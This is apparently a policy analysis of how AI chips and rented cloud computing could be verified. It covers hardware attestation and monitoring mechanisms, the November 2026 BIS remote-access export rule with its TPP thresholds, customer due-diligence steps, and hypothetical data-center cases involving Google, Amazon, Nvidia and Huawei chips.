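| Cloud billing records, refusal of service by cloud providers, export controls | Deployable now | No |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for large sites; near-term for identifying AI work | No |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term with evasive ones | Partly, since it may need new training data for other chips |
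| Customer verification | Near-term | No |
| Chip registry | Near-term; analysis of trade data deployable now | No |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and plants | Deployable now in part; near-term for a complete system | No |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside the chip | Not with outside equipment |
| Location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Yes |
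| Remote attestation | Near-term with existing features; requires R&D against hostile states | Yes |
| Attestation of the work a chip does | Requires R&D | Yes |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Partly, since the cheapest version uses the H100's counters |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Partly, since other chips need their own adaptations |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Requires R&D | No, but one version needs the designer's firmware |
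| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | No, but every designer must add them |
| Remote shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative | No, but every designer must add it |
| Licenses for large training runs | Deployable now as a reporting duty; requires R&D if the chip enforces them | No |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' cryptographic keys | Speculative | No |

The near-term ratings for location tracking and attestation rely on features of the H100, such as its built-in key. Public documents do not clearly show that individual TPU, Trainium2 or Ascend chips have equivalent features. The near-term ratings therefore hold for Nvidia's chips but are uncertain for Google's and Amazon's, and both methods are out of reach for Huawei's chips unless Huawei cooperates.

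Even for Nvidia, some of the evidence may be out of date. Ansari gave a low rating to attesting the work a chip does, partly because Petrie and colleagues observed in April 2025 that Nvidia's system could not yet protect jobs running on several GPUs. Ansari also cautions that the ratings are a personal assessment of published work, not a formal survey of experts.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty tend to be the least mature. Physical inspection is an important exception and works for any chip.

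### Rivals that trust neither the inspectors nor the hardware

The main objection to these proposals is that rival governments will not accept them. China has already questioned Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip, and the United States would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese-made monitoring device in Google's data centers. Inspectors might be spies, and a device that monitors AI work could leak valuable models or contain a hidden off-switch.

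Advocates reply that each side could examine the devices for itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's full design and letting each side compare it with randomly chosen finished chips. Several processors from different manufacturers could also perform the same check, so that a rigged processor's result would differ from the others'.

Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't secretly altered a chip. Their gateway therefore doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter, which contains no computer, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

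The gateway largely resolves the objection about untrustworthy hardware, but not the objection about inspectors. Inspectors still have to enter the building to look for hidden connections, just as they have to examine a FlexHEG's enclosure. Mutual inspection makes this fairer because each side gets the same access it gives. Baker and colleagues point out that severe shared risks led rivals to cooperate on arms control during the Cold War. But Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support from the start, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis. The technical literature therefore provides little evidence that Washington and Beijing would agree to inspections.

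Inspections may be more realistic outside China and the United States. Malaysia, for example, could invite a neutral body to count the Ascends and Nvidia GPUs in its data centers, if its purchase contracts allow this. Neither China nor the United States would then have to open a site at home. This could be done without a formal treaty, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers informal and unilateral measures. The United States could offer easier access to American chips in return, which would give Malaysia a reason to include its Ascends in the count.

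## Verifying the cloud customer instead of the chip

A cloud provider can identify who rents its chips through customer verification, and the work is much the same for a TPU or an Ascend as for an Nvidia GPU. A neutral body that counted every Ascend chip and Nvidia GPU in Malaysia's data centers would learn where the chips are but not who rents them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the same limit.

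US export rules now give many data centers abroad a strong reason to do this work. The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), can require a license when a data center outside the United States supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, the export-control measure of computing power. BIS added the section through its interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

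### Six steps for a cloud provider

Suppose a software company in Singapore asks a Malaysian neocloud for 400 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The neocloud could proceed as follows:

1. **Identify the customer.** The neocloud gets the company's registration number, address and directors' names and compares them with the public register. It also asks whether the company will use the GPUs itself or resell the capacity.
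2. **Trace the ownership.** The neocloud follows the shareholders upward until it reaches an owner that nobody else controls. If a Cayman Islands holding company owns the Singapore company, and a company in Hangzhou owns the holding company, then the ultimate parent is in China.
3. **Measure the computing supplied.** The neocloud multiplies the number of chips by the TPP of each. At 36,000 TPP per B200, 400 GPUs come to 14.4 million TPP.
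4. **Ask about the end use.** The customer explains what it will run and for whom. The neocloud later compares this explanation with its billing records.
5. **Keep records.** The neocloud keeps the documents, the calculation and the names of the staff who approved the order, because its hardware suppliers and BIS may ask for them.
6. **Refuse the order, reduce it or seek a license.** With a Chinese ultimate parent and 14.4 million TPP, the neocloud needs a license. It could instead offer 333 GPUs, which come to just under 12 million TPP, if it supplies no other Chinese customers.

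None of these steps requires the chip designer's help. The third step requires the chip's TPP, but anyone can calculate it from the speeds that Google, Amazon and Huawei publish. A provider can therefore find out who is renting an Ascend without a secret key, firmware update or permission from Huawei.

The neocloud also has to repeat the check, because customers change owners and find new uses for computing they already rent. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists changes of use after installation among the questions compliance officers should ask. It also distinguishes the customer who signs the contract from the company that ultimately benefits.

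Customer verification relies on documents, and much of the evidence comes from the customer, who may lie. A determined buyer can often find a lawyer to set up another shell company, and a neocloud with unsold capacity has a financial reason not to investigate closely. A location check, by contrast, produces a signature that is difficult to forge.

### Earlier attempts to make it a legal duty

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The requirement would have applied regardless of which chip the customer used. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

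President Biden left office a year later without issuing a final rule. On his first day back, President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The duty to identify customers still had a legal basis because it rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

Congress has tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access through cloud services under the Export Control Reform Act and leave the details to later regulations. The House passed versions of the bill in September 2024 and January 2026, but it has not become law (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

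The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, mainly covers direct sales of advanced chips to China, but one part addresses remote access. It was not law in early December 2026, so cloud providers had no duties under it.

BIS meanwhile encouraged customer checks through guidance and license conditions. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement on data centers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS told exporters to treat such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

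In January 2026 BIS added conditions that apply only to companies seeking a license to export H200-class chips to China or Macau. The recipient must have rigorous procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026). The applicant must also list any remote users that are in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or have an ultimate parent there.

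### What section 744.24 requires

The November rule is much broader. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI hardware if it knows that the hardware is for a data center that gives, or will give, "covered companies" access to more than 12 million TPP. A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This group contains 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

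The license requirement covers chips in class 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers in class 4A090 and the related ".z" items, along with associated software and technology. BIS will consider license applications case by case. No license exceptions are available, and a company can't avoid the requirement by building a US chip into a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of US content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply when the company knows about the restricted use.

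#### The supplier's duty

A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must find out how the data center checks its customers, and those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A neocloud with poor customer records may therefore struggle to buy GPUs, even if its own country's laws don't require customer records.

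This pressure is weaker for custom chips, because Google is both supplier and operator when it sends TPUs to its own data center. If Broadcom were the exporter, it would have to question Google, which is one of its largest customers.

#### The operator's duty

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center starts supplying covered companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license. WilmerHale notes that the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

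According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships hardware without a license must warn the recipient that computing above the threshold for these customers requires a license, and that whoever uses or transfers the hardware for this purpose must obtain it. BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a license for a particular transaction.

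#### Which owners count

Law firms describe the customers differently. Jones Day includes companies located in the listed countries and those owned or controlled by people there. Most other firms say the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The difference matters for the Shanghai office of a German carmaker, which is in China but has neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent there.

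The broader wording may come from BIS's due diligence instructions. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes language about "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. So a provider should ask about a Chinese investor with a 10% stake in a Singapore company, even though that stake alone would not usually make the investor the ultimate parent. When in doubt, a cautious provider would count the customer toward the threshold or ask BIS.

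### The threshold in GPUs, TPUs, Trainiums and Ascends

The smallest number of chips that exceeds the threshold is the first whole number above:

12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

National Law Review did this calculation for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The other rows below use the same calculation with the approximate TPP figures given earlier for custom and Chinese chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
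|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Google TPU v5e | 3,152 | 3,808 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,912 | 326 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,672 | 1,125 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,160 | 596 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 to 12,800 | 938 to 1,001 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR or 950DT | 8,000 | 1,501 |

At 16 chips per server, 71 Trainium2 servers would be enough to exceed the threshold. Five of Nvidia's 72-GPU B200 racks would also exceed it, but four would not. The Ascend rows show only how much hardware has the same TPP, because it is uncertain how the rule applies to Huawei's chips.

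These numbers are small by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A provider can reach the new threshold with less than a tenth of that, at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

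The threshold is still high enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model with 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links and the same TPP. A company that rented 757 such GPUs, one too few to cross the threshold, would need:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or about five months

This assumes the smaller cluster would be equally efficient. Five months is slow for a leading laboratory, but one willing to wait could still train a model of this kind.

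TPP measures how fast the rented chips can compute, not how much computing the customer does with them, so a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it. To address this, BIS could also limit total chip-hours, which providers already record for billing.

#### An older control with a 50% test

The new threshold applies alongside section 744.23, which BIS reads as already covering some remote use. According to WilmerHale, BIS says that an exporter needs a license when a covered company is the buyer of the chips or uses more than half of a data center's computing power remotely. The two tests can produce different results for the same number of chips:

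| H100s at the site | H100s rented to one Chinese company | TPP supplied | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 2,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |

A compliance officer at a small neocloud should therefore check the share as well as the total. The 50% test applies to chips from any designer, provided they are subject to US controls.

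### Linked data centers, intermediaries and divided orders

A provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two of its own buildings. BIS adds up the capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and it counts digital links as well as physical ones. As BIS apparently intends the count, it also includes all covered customers together. If a provider supplies 300 B200s to one Chinese company and 100 H100s to another, the total is:

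300 × 36,000 + 100 × 15,832 = 12,383,200 TPP

Neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do.

This could affect Google and Amazon more than a small neocloud, because they run many data centers on shared networks. Amazon designs its cloud regions to be largely independent, so it might argue they are not linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and to consider keeping the computing they supply to covered companies separate from the rest.

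The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a Canadian AI company rents GPUs in Thailand to train a model for a client in Beijing. The Canadian company isn't covered, but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the control applies when a permitted customer trains models for a covered company, helps train them or supplies models to one. The provider in Thailand therefore has to ask who its customer's clients are, because an ownership register doesn't list them. A contract can require the customer to disclose its clients, but the provider may never see evidence that the disclosure is true.

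A Chinese company could also split its order among providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, it would have 7,000 H100s without taking any provider over the threshold. Training one model across all ten would be difficult, and BIS might then argue that the customer had linked the data centers. Splitting the order would work much better for running finished models, since each cluster can answer users' requests by itself.

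No single provider could detect this, even if it followed the six steps carefully. Detecting it would require combining the records of all ten, and section 744.24 does not require routine reports about customers below the threshold. If providers confidentially reported each covered customer's ultimate parent and rented TPP to BIS, the agency could find such cases. Providers outside the United States would probably resist, because their customer lists are valuable and their countries' privacy laws may restrict disclosure.

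### Recommendation systems and the February deadline

BIS made one exception, for computing that a data center provides exclusively for a "commercial recommender system". Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content. ByteDance, for example, might rent chips in Malaysia to choose which videos TikTok users see next. To use the exception, the company must report the arrangement to BIS.

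The exception does not cover a system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. If ByteDance used the same chips to write captions for the videos, it would probably lose the exception.

To apply the exception, someone has to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is. Recommendation models and language models often use the same accelerators, and a customer could switch quickly from one to the other. A provider could put the customer on a separate cluster and watch for changes in network traffic or memory use. Software that classifies computing jobs could help, but researchers have tested it mainly with customers who were not trying to hide their work. For the riskiest customers, an auditor may need to inspect the software they run, with their consent.

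Data centers that already supplied "significant" computing power to covered companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license (not just apply for one) if they want to continue. A data center that continues without a license faces future export restrictions, which could keep it from getting more chips.

The rule does not define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means more than 12 million TPP, but an operator just below that level cannot be sure of that. Operators could ask BIS to add that number to this provision before the comment period ends in January.

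### Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries

The rule separately requires licenses for advanced AI hardware sent to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will rent it. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and works with the agency. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list.

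The exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent does not extend to section 744.24, the rule on remote access. If Amazon brought Trainium servers into Malaysia without a country-based license, it would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP of their capacity to covered companies. The exclusion requires monthly reports, each due on the first business day of the following month, that describe hardware shipments and the parties to them. BIS would therefore learn how many servers Amazon had installed but not necessarily which companies rented them a year later.

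### Data centers inside the United States, and Ascends abroad

A cloud provider can verify its customers whatever chips they use, but section 744.24 applies only when a company exports, reexports or transfers hardware subject to US export controls. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips there have not left the country, and under the EAR an in-country transfer is one within a foreign country. BIS's explanation also refers to data centers outside the United States.

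A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 TPUs in Iowa without Google needing a license under section 744.24. Google could face other restrictions if it knew that the work supported weapons or military intelligence. The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud companies to identify such customers, but it never took effect, and the November rule does not require them to do so either.

How BIS would count capacity is less certain when a provider links a US data center with one abroad. If a Chinese customer uses 8 million TPP in Virginia and 6 million in Singapore, BIS might count only the 6 million in Singapore or all 14 million. The references to foreign data centers suggest the lower figure, but BIS could settle the question with one sentence when it revises the rule.

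The answer is unsettled for Ascend chips. As written, section 744.24 probably covers many of them through the foreign direct product rule, so a Malaysian operator that used 1,600 Ascend 950s to serve Chinese companies could need a US license. However, none of the law-firm analyses of the November rule discussed here addresses that case, and Huawei's production chain is hard to examine from outside.

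The uncertainty also affects data centers that use several kinds of chip. Suppose an operator in Johor supplies Chinese companies with 600 H100s, which provide 9.5 million TPP, and 500 Ascend 910Cs, which provide at least 6 million. The operator is well above the threshold if BIS counts both, for a total of about 15.5 million, but below it if BIS excludes the Ascends. An operator that wants more Nvidia GPUs would be wise to count both and to ask BIS for a written answer.

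An operator that has only Huawei's Ascend chips has less to lose, and Huawei has no reason to demand the operator's customer list for BIS. Malaysia could close this gap with a national law requiring every large cloud provider to identify its customers, regardless of who designed the provider's chips or whether US technology went into them.

### The Megaspeed allegations

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, makes the rule's emphasis on ownership easier to understand. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade US export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company. These were allegations, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diverted chips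 and described Megaspeed as owned and operated outside China.

According to the Times, Megaspeed separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. A check of where it was registered would have found Singapore, and a check of its current shareholders might have found no Chinese parent, if Nvidia's description was right. Neither check would show whether people in China still controlled the business through loans, contracts or a right to buy it back.

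BIS seems to have had such arrangements in mind when it wrote, in its explanation of the rule, that ownership checks should keep companies from avoiding the controls "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A supplier selling to a recently separated company should therefore ask who paid for the GPUs, who appoints the managers, where they make the main decisions and whether the former parent has become the main customer. If the ultimate parent is in China, selling the company even one advanced chip would require a license.

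Ownership would not settle the whole case. A company with no Chinese owners could still rent most of its chips to Chinese customers, and even if it rented them none, it could still have smuggled chips out of the building. The supplier would need to see the customer list to investigate the rental allegation and count the chips in person to investigate the smuggling allegation.

### Can BIS regulate computing power as well as chips?

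The legal basis for parts of the rule is uncertain, mainly because BIS has long taken a different position. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and in 2014 it reaffirmed this view, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. For example, when a customer in Shenzhen rents a GPU in Malaysia, the GPU stays in Malaysia and the customer receives the results of a calculation.

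As further evidence of a problem, WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access, but then issued the rule without one. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

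BIS's best defense is that it is still regulating chips. Section 744.24 requires a license to send hardware to a data center for a particular use, and BIS has for decades restricted exports based on how they will be used. The Export Control Reform Act also defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. If a data center switches a GPU from serving Malaysian banks to training a model for a Chinese company, BIS can plausibly call this a change in end use, even though the GPU never moves.

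That argument is persuasive for new exports, where a supplier ships a physical chip and knows what the recipient plans to do with it, but less so for a data center that has served the same Chinese customer since before the rule. BIS requires a license to continue that service after 17 February 2027, even though neither the chip's location nor its use has changed. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not specify which existing prohibition such a license would lift.

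BIS also maintains that selling chips to a data center mainly for a Chinese company's remote use already required a license under its October 2023 rule, which covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. This claim is even harder to defend. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. In May 2025 BIS described some training for Chinese companies as a red flag, which would have been odd if it already prohibited such training in general. In its 31 May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) also indicated that bona fide data-center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop ongoing use.

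BIS says that companies in violation should report themselves, but a company that relied on the old position may then be confessing to something a court would not consider a violation. If it stays silent and BIS later wins, it could receive a heavier penalty. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable and advises companies to consider raising concerns in the comment process.

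A court may take a long time to resolve the dispute, because export law exempts many of BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company might be able to get a ruling only by defending itself in an enforcement case, and few would want to risk their supply of chips to do that. Congress could settle the matter for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Congress could also extend the duty to cloud companies inside the United States, where a Chinese customer can still rent TPUs or Trainiums without a license under section 744.24.

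## Applying both kinds of check to five data centers

The five sites below are hypothetical, but each is close to something companies already run or have proposed. All their accelerators have a TPP above 4,800 and therefore fall into class 3A090.a. The sites differ in who has to act next. The legal assessments use the remote-access rule in force since 19 November 2026 and the June 2026 amendment containing the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 4 December.

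### Google's TPUs in its own Malaysian data center

Google keeps 18,820 TPU v7s at a site it owns and runs. It is the only company that can vouch for the hardware, because it holds the records of what each machine should contain. An auditor can still compare Google's chip count with Broadcom's deliveries.

Google also rents 400 of these TPUs to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. They make up about 2% of the site but supply 14.8 million TPP, more than the 12 million a data center can supply to Chinese companies without a license. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for data centers run by US-headquartered companies. Google must therefore get a license or cut the order to 325 TPUs.

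BIS can enforce both checks because Google is a California company, and Malaysian officials can enter the building. Neither check would reveal what Google's own teams do with the remaining TPUs. Google isn't its own customer, so customer verification creates no record of the models it trains there. This gap matters little for a rule about Chinese companies but would matter a lot for one about powerful models in general.

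### A neocloud's Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia

A Malaysian neocloud with no US parent has 2,000 B200s. It rents 1,700 to Japanese and Indonesian companies that it has vetted carefully, and 300 are idle. One weekend a manager ships 200 of the idle GPUs to Shenzhen.

Here the neocloud has its own inventory, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can attest to B200s, and an auditor can count them. According to Le Monde Informatique, Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery to confirm that GPUs are still in authorized areas. Any of these checks could reveal that 200 GPUs are missing.

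The customer records would not reveal the theft, because every customer still receives the GPUs it pays for, the bills are correct and no owner is in China. The stolen GPUs total 7.2 million TPP, which the neocloud could have rented to a Chinese company without exceeding the threshold for remote use, but sending even one B200 to Shenzhen requires a license.

The accuracy of the neocloud's records also depends on what it knows about resellers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law-firm analysis, says "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the license requirement even in an allied country. Katten recommends contracts that ban resale and use by restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or drop a customer. Such a contract would help the neocloud demand a reseller's customer list, but the reseller could still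 leave someone off it.

BIS has no officers with police powers in Malaysia, so its main threat is to cut off future GPUs. Malaysia can search the building and question the manager. It also requires notice before exports of US-origin AI chips, so the missing notification would itself be evidence.

### Trainiums in an Emirati company's building

An Emirati telecom company's data center houses 8,000 Trainium3 chips. Amazon owns and operates the chips under an arrangement like its AI Factories, and the telecom company's guards control who enters the building.

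Amazon could attest to the chips under the June amendment if Commerce accepted its control as secure. Its servers would show that they were running normally, but Amazon's published attestation system identifies the host server, not each accelerator, so someone would still have to count the chips. The Emirati company would have to let that person in. The House Rules Committee's text would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in an exported chip's "physical security", which seems to include the company that employs the guards.

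Amazon's billing system lists the host as the site's only customer. But the host might share the computing power with a ministry, a university and the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. If the subsidiary used 596 of the Trainiums, about 7% of the site, it would exceed the threshold. Amazon would learn this only if its contract required the host to name its users, or if the host asked Amazon to set up separate accounts for them.

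The export license may be the best opportunity to require this. Holland & Knight reports that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. BIS could make the license conditional on an annual count and a current list of users. It has set similar license conditions before. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, Chinese buyers of H200-class chips must screen for unauthorized remote users.

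If the Emirati company bought the Trainiums instead, which Amazon plans to allow from late 2027, it would probably operate them too. Amazon would then know less about both the chips and the users.

### Ascends in a Huawei cloud region in Thailand

Huawei runs 2,000 Ascend 910Cs in Thailand and rents them out. Like Google in Malaysia, it is the designer, operator and cloud provider. It can count its chips, check their firmware and identify the companies that pay for them, but unlike Google, it has no reason to share the results with BIS.

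At the lower estimate of 12,000 TPP each, the site supplies 24 million TPP. If Chinese companies rented 1,001 of the chips, they would exceed the threshold. BIS could argue that the foreign direct product rule brings the Ascends under section 744.24 of the export regulations and that Huawei needs a license, but Huawei is unlikely to apply for one.

BIS has more influence over Huawei's customers. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) interprets the May 2025 guidance as effectively prohibiting anyone, American or not, from using an Ascend 910C. Mondaq says more cautiously that such activities risk a violation and that companies should first confirm with the supplier that all required authorizations are in place. A Thai bank that also wants Nvidia GPUs would be wise to ask Huawei for this confirmation, but would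 probably not get it. BIS would still have to argue that a bank renting time on an Ascend is "using" the chip.

Thailand can do much more. It could send inspectors to count the Ascends and require Huawei's local subsidiary to hand over its customer list. Neither step depends on features of the chip. It is unclear whether Thailand would do this for Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that it may downgrade the status under US export controls of countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. That gives Thailand a reason to cooperate on Nvidia GPUs, but Thai officials may not consider ordinary rentals of Ascends to be evasion.

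### A developer's own Ascend cluster in China

An AI developer in Shenzhen owns 8,000 Ascend 910Cs and trains its own models on them. The cluster's 96 million TPP is eight times the remote-access threshold, but nobody is providing remote access, so there is no customer for a cloud provider to verify.

Only the developer and Huawei can vouch for the chips. The Chinese government could order an inspection or require a report on the training run, but the United States has no practical way to do either. It would have to rely on satellite images, leaked sales records, intelligence or an employee who discloses information.

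Customer verification misses owner-operated clusters everywhere, but export licensing fills part of this gap for Nvidia's GPUs. A Chinese company can't get its own B200s without a license, and Katten notes that BIS still presumes it will deny direct sales to such companies, apart from a limited route for less powerful chips. BIS reviews applications for remote computing case by case, so it treats buying more strictly than renting. But BIS can't realistically stop a company in Shenzhen from buying Ascends from Huawei.

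A company outside China can also own its chips and work for a Chinese client. Suppose a Canadian developer uses its own 800 H100s in Thailand to train a model for a company in Beijing. Section 744.24 covers computing supplied "to or for" Chinese companies, so BIS could plausibly apply it here. But because the developer owns the chips, no separate provider would ask about its clients. A hardware supplier would ask before shipping more GPUs, but a developer that already had enough might never be asked.

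### Where the two checks disagree

| Site | Who can vouch for the hardware | Result of a chip-level check | Result of customer verification | Who can enforce the checks | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs in Malaysia | Google, with Broadcom's delivery records | All 18,820 TPUs are present | A Chinese-owned customer has 400 TPUs, so Google needs a license | The US, and Malaysia on site | What Google's own teams run |
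| A neocloud's Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia | The neocloud, Nvidia or an auditor | 200 of 2,000 GPUs are missing | Every known customer is acceptable | Malaysia, and the US by withholding supplies | Customers behind resellers |
| Trainiums in an Emirati company's building | Amazon, if the host gives it access | The servers are running, but someone must count the chips | The only customer is the host | The US through Amazon, and the UAE on site | Whom the host shares the chips with |
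| Ascends in Huawei's Thai cloud region | Huawei | None for the US; Thailand could count the chips | None for the US; Thailand could demand the customer list | Thailand | For the US, nearly everything |
| A developer's own Ascends in China | The developer and Huawei | None outside China | Not applicable, because there is no provider | China | Outside China, the number of chips and what they do |

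Better location technology would not help with Google's unlicensed customer, because every TPU is where it should be. The neocloud is missing GPUs that no customer took, so stricter ownership checks would not help there. An official who could run only one check at each site would do better to check customers at Google, because a stolen TPU would be hard to resell, and hardware at the neocloud, because almost any AI company would buy its B200s.

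An auditor could find this theft at the neocloud by checking a small sample. With 10% of the GPUs missing, an auditor who asked to see 30 chosen at random from the inventory would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The manager might claim that a missing GPU had been sent for repair, so the auditor would also need to contact the repair company.

Comparing the two kinds of records can also reveal problems that neither shows alone. Suppose the manager keeps all 2,000 GPUs in the building but secretly rents the 300 idle ones to a company in Shenzhen for cash. The GPUs pass every location check, and the official customer list looks clean. But Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy each GPU is. If those 300 GPUs ran at full load for a 30-day month, the data would show 216,000 GPU-hours that no recorded customer had paid for. An auditor could then ask the neocloud about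 those hours, which might have an innocent explanation, such as testing or its own research.

This comparison is less reliable if the operator has the technical skill to alter the agent's workload reports. Electricity bills would be a useful second source.

The checks at the Emirati site are consistent with each other, but both depend on the host. The host's guards decide whether an auditor can count the Trainiums, and its managers know who uses them. A host that wanted to hide a Chinese user could obstruct both checks, so BIS should not treat two clean results there as independent evidence.

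### One customer with H100s and Ascends

Some operators will have both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Suppose another Malaysian neocloud rents 500 H100s to a Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent and supplies no other Chinese customers:

500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP

The customer then rents 400 Ascend 910Cs as well. The neocloud's position depends on whether BIS counts them:

| Chips that BIS counts | TPP supplied | Above 12 million? |
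|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 H100s and 400 Ascends at 12,000 TPP each | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s and 400 Ascends at 12,800 TPP each | 13.0 million | Yes |

With slightly fewer Ascends, the answer would also depend on which estimate of their speed BIS used. The total exceeds 12 million with 320 chips at the higher estimate, but it takes 341 at the lower one.

If the Ascends don't count, the neocloud could rent the customer another 257 H100s without a license. The customer would then have at least 16.8 million TPP, 40% more than the threshold, and the neocloud could keep adding Ascends.

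The available descriptions of the rule suggest that Ascend chips count. WilmerHale defines "aggregate TPP" as the sum across all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, and National Law Review defines it as the sum across all the chips in a group. Neither definition excludes chips from particular designers. But BIS describes the rule's target as computing power "based on U.S. technology", and an Ascend made without any US technology or equipment would not fit that description. Counting the 910C seems the better reading because many of its dies reportedly came from TSMC, but BIS has not settled the question.

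Counting the Ascends would affect the H100s too. The neocloud may have imported the H100s legally and supplied them for months without exceeding the threshold. Once the Ascends bring the total above 12 million, BIS could treat the H100s as having changed to a restricted use. According to National Law Review, such a change can require a new authorization even for chips already installed abroad. Buying from Huawei could therefore put an operator's Nvidia service in violation.

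Leaving the Ascends out would not always help the operator, because BIS also reads an older control as requiring a license when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Suppose the site has 900 H100s and 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in total. The customer's share is:

H100s only: 7.9 million ÷ 14.2 million ≈ 56%

H100s and Ascends: 12.7 million ÷ 26.2 million ≈ 48%

If BIS ignores the Ascends, the customer uses more than half of the site. If BIS counts them, the customer uses less than half of the site but more than 12 million TPP. On BIS's reading of the two controls, the neocloud needs a license either way.

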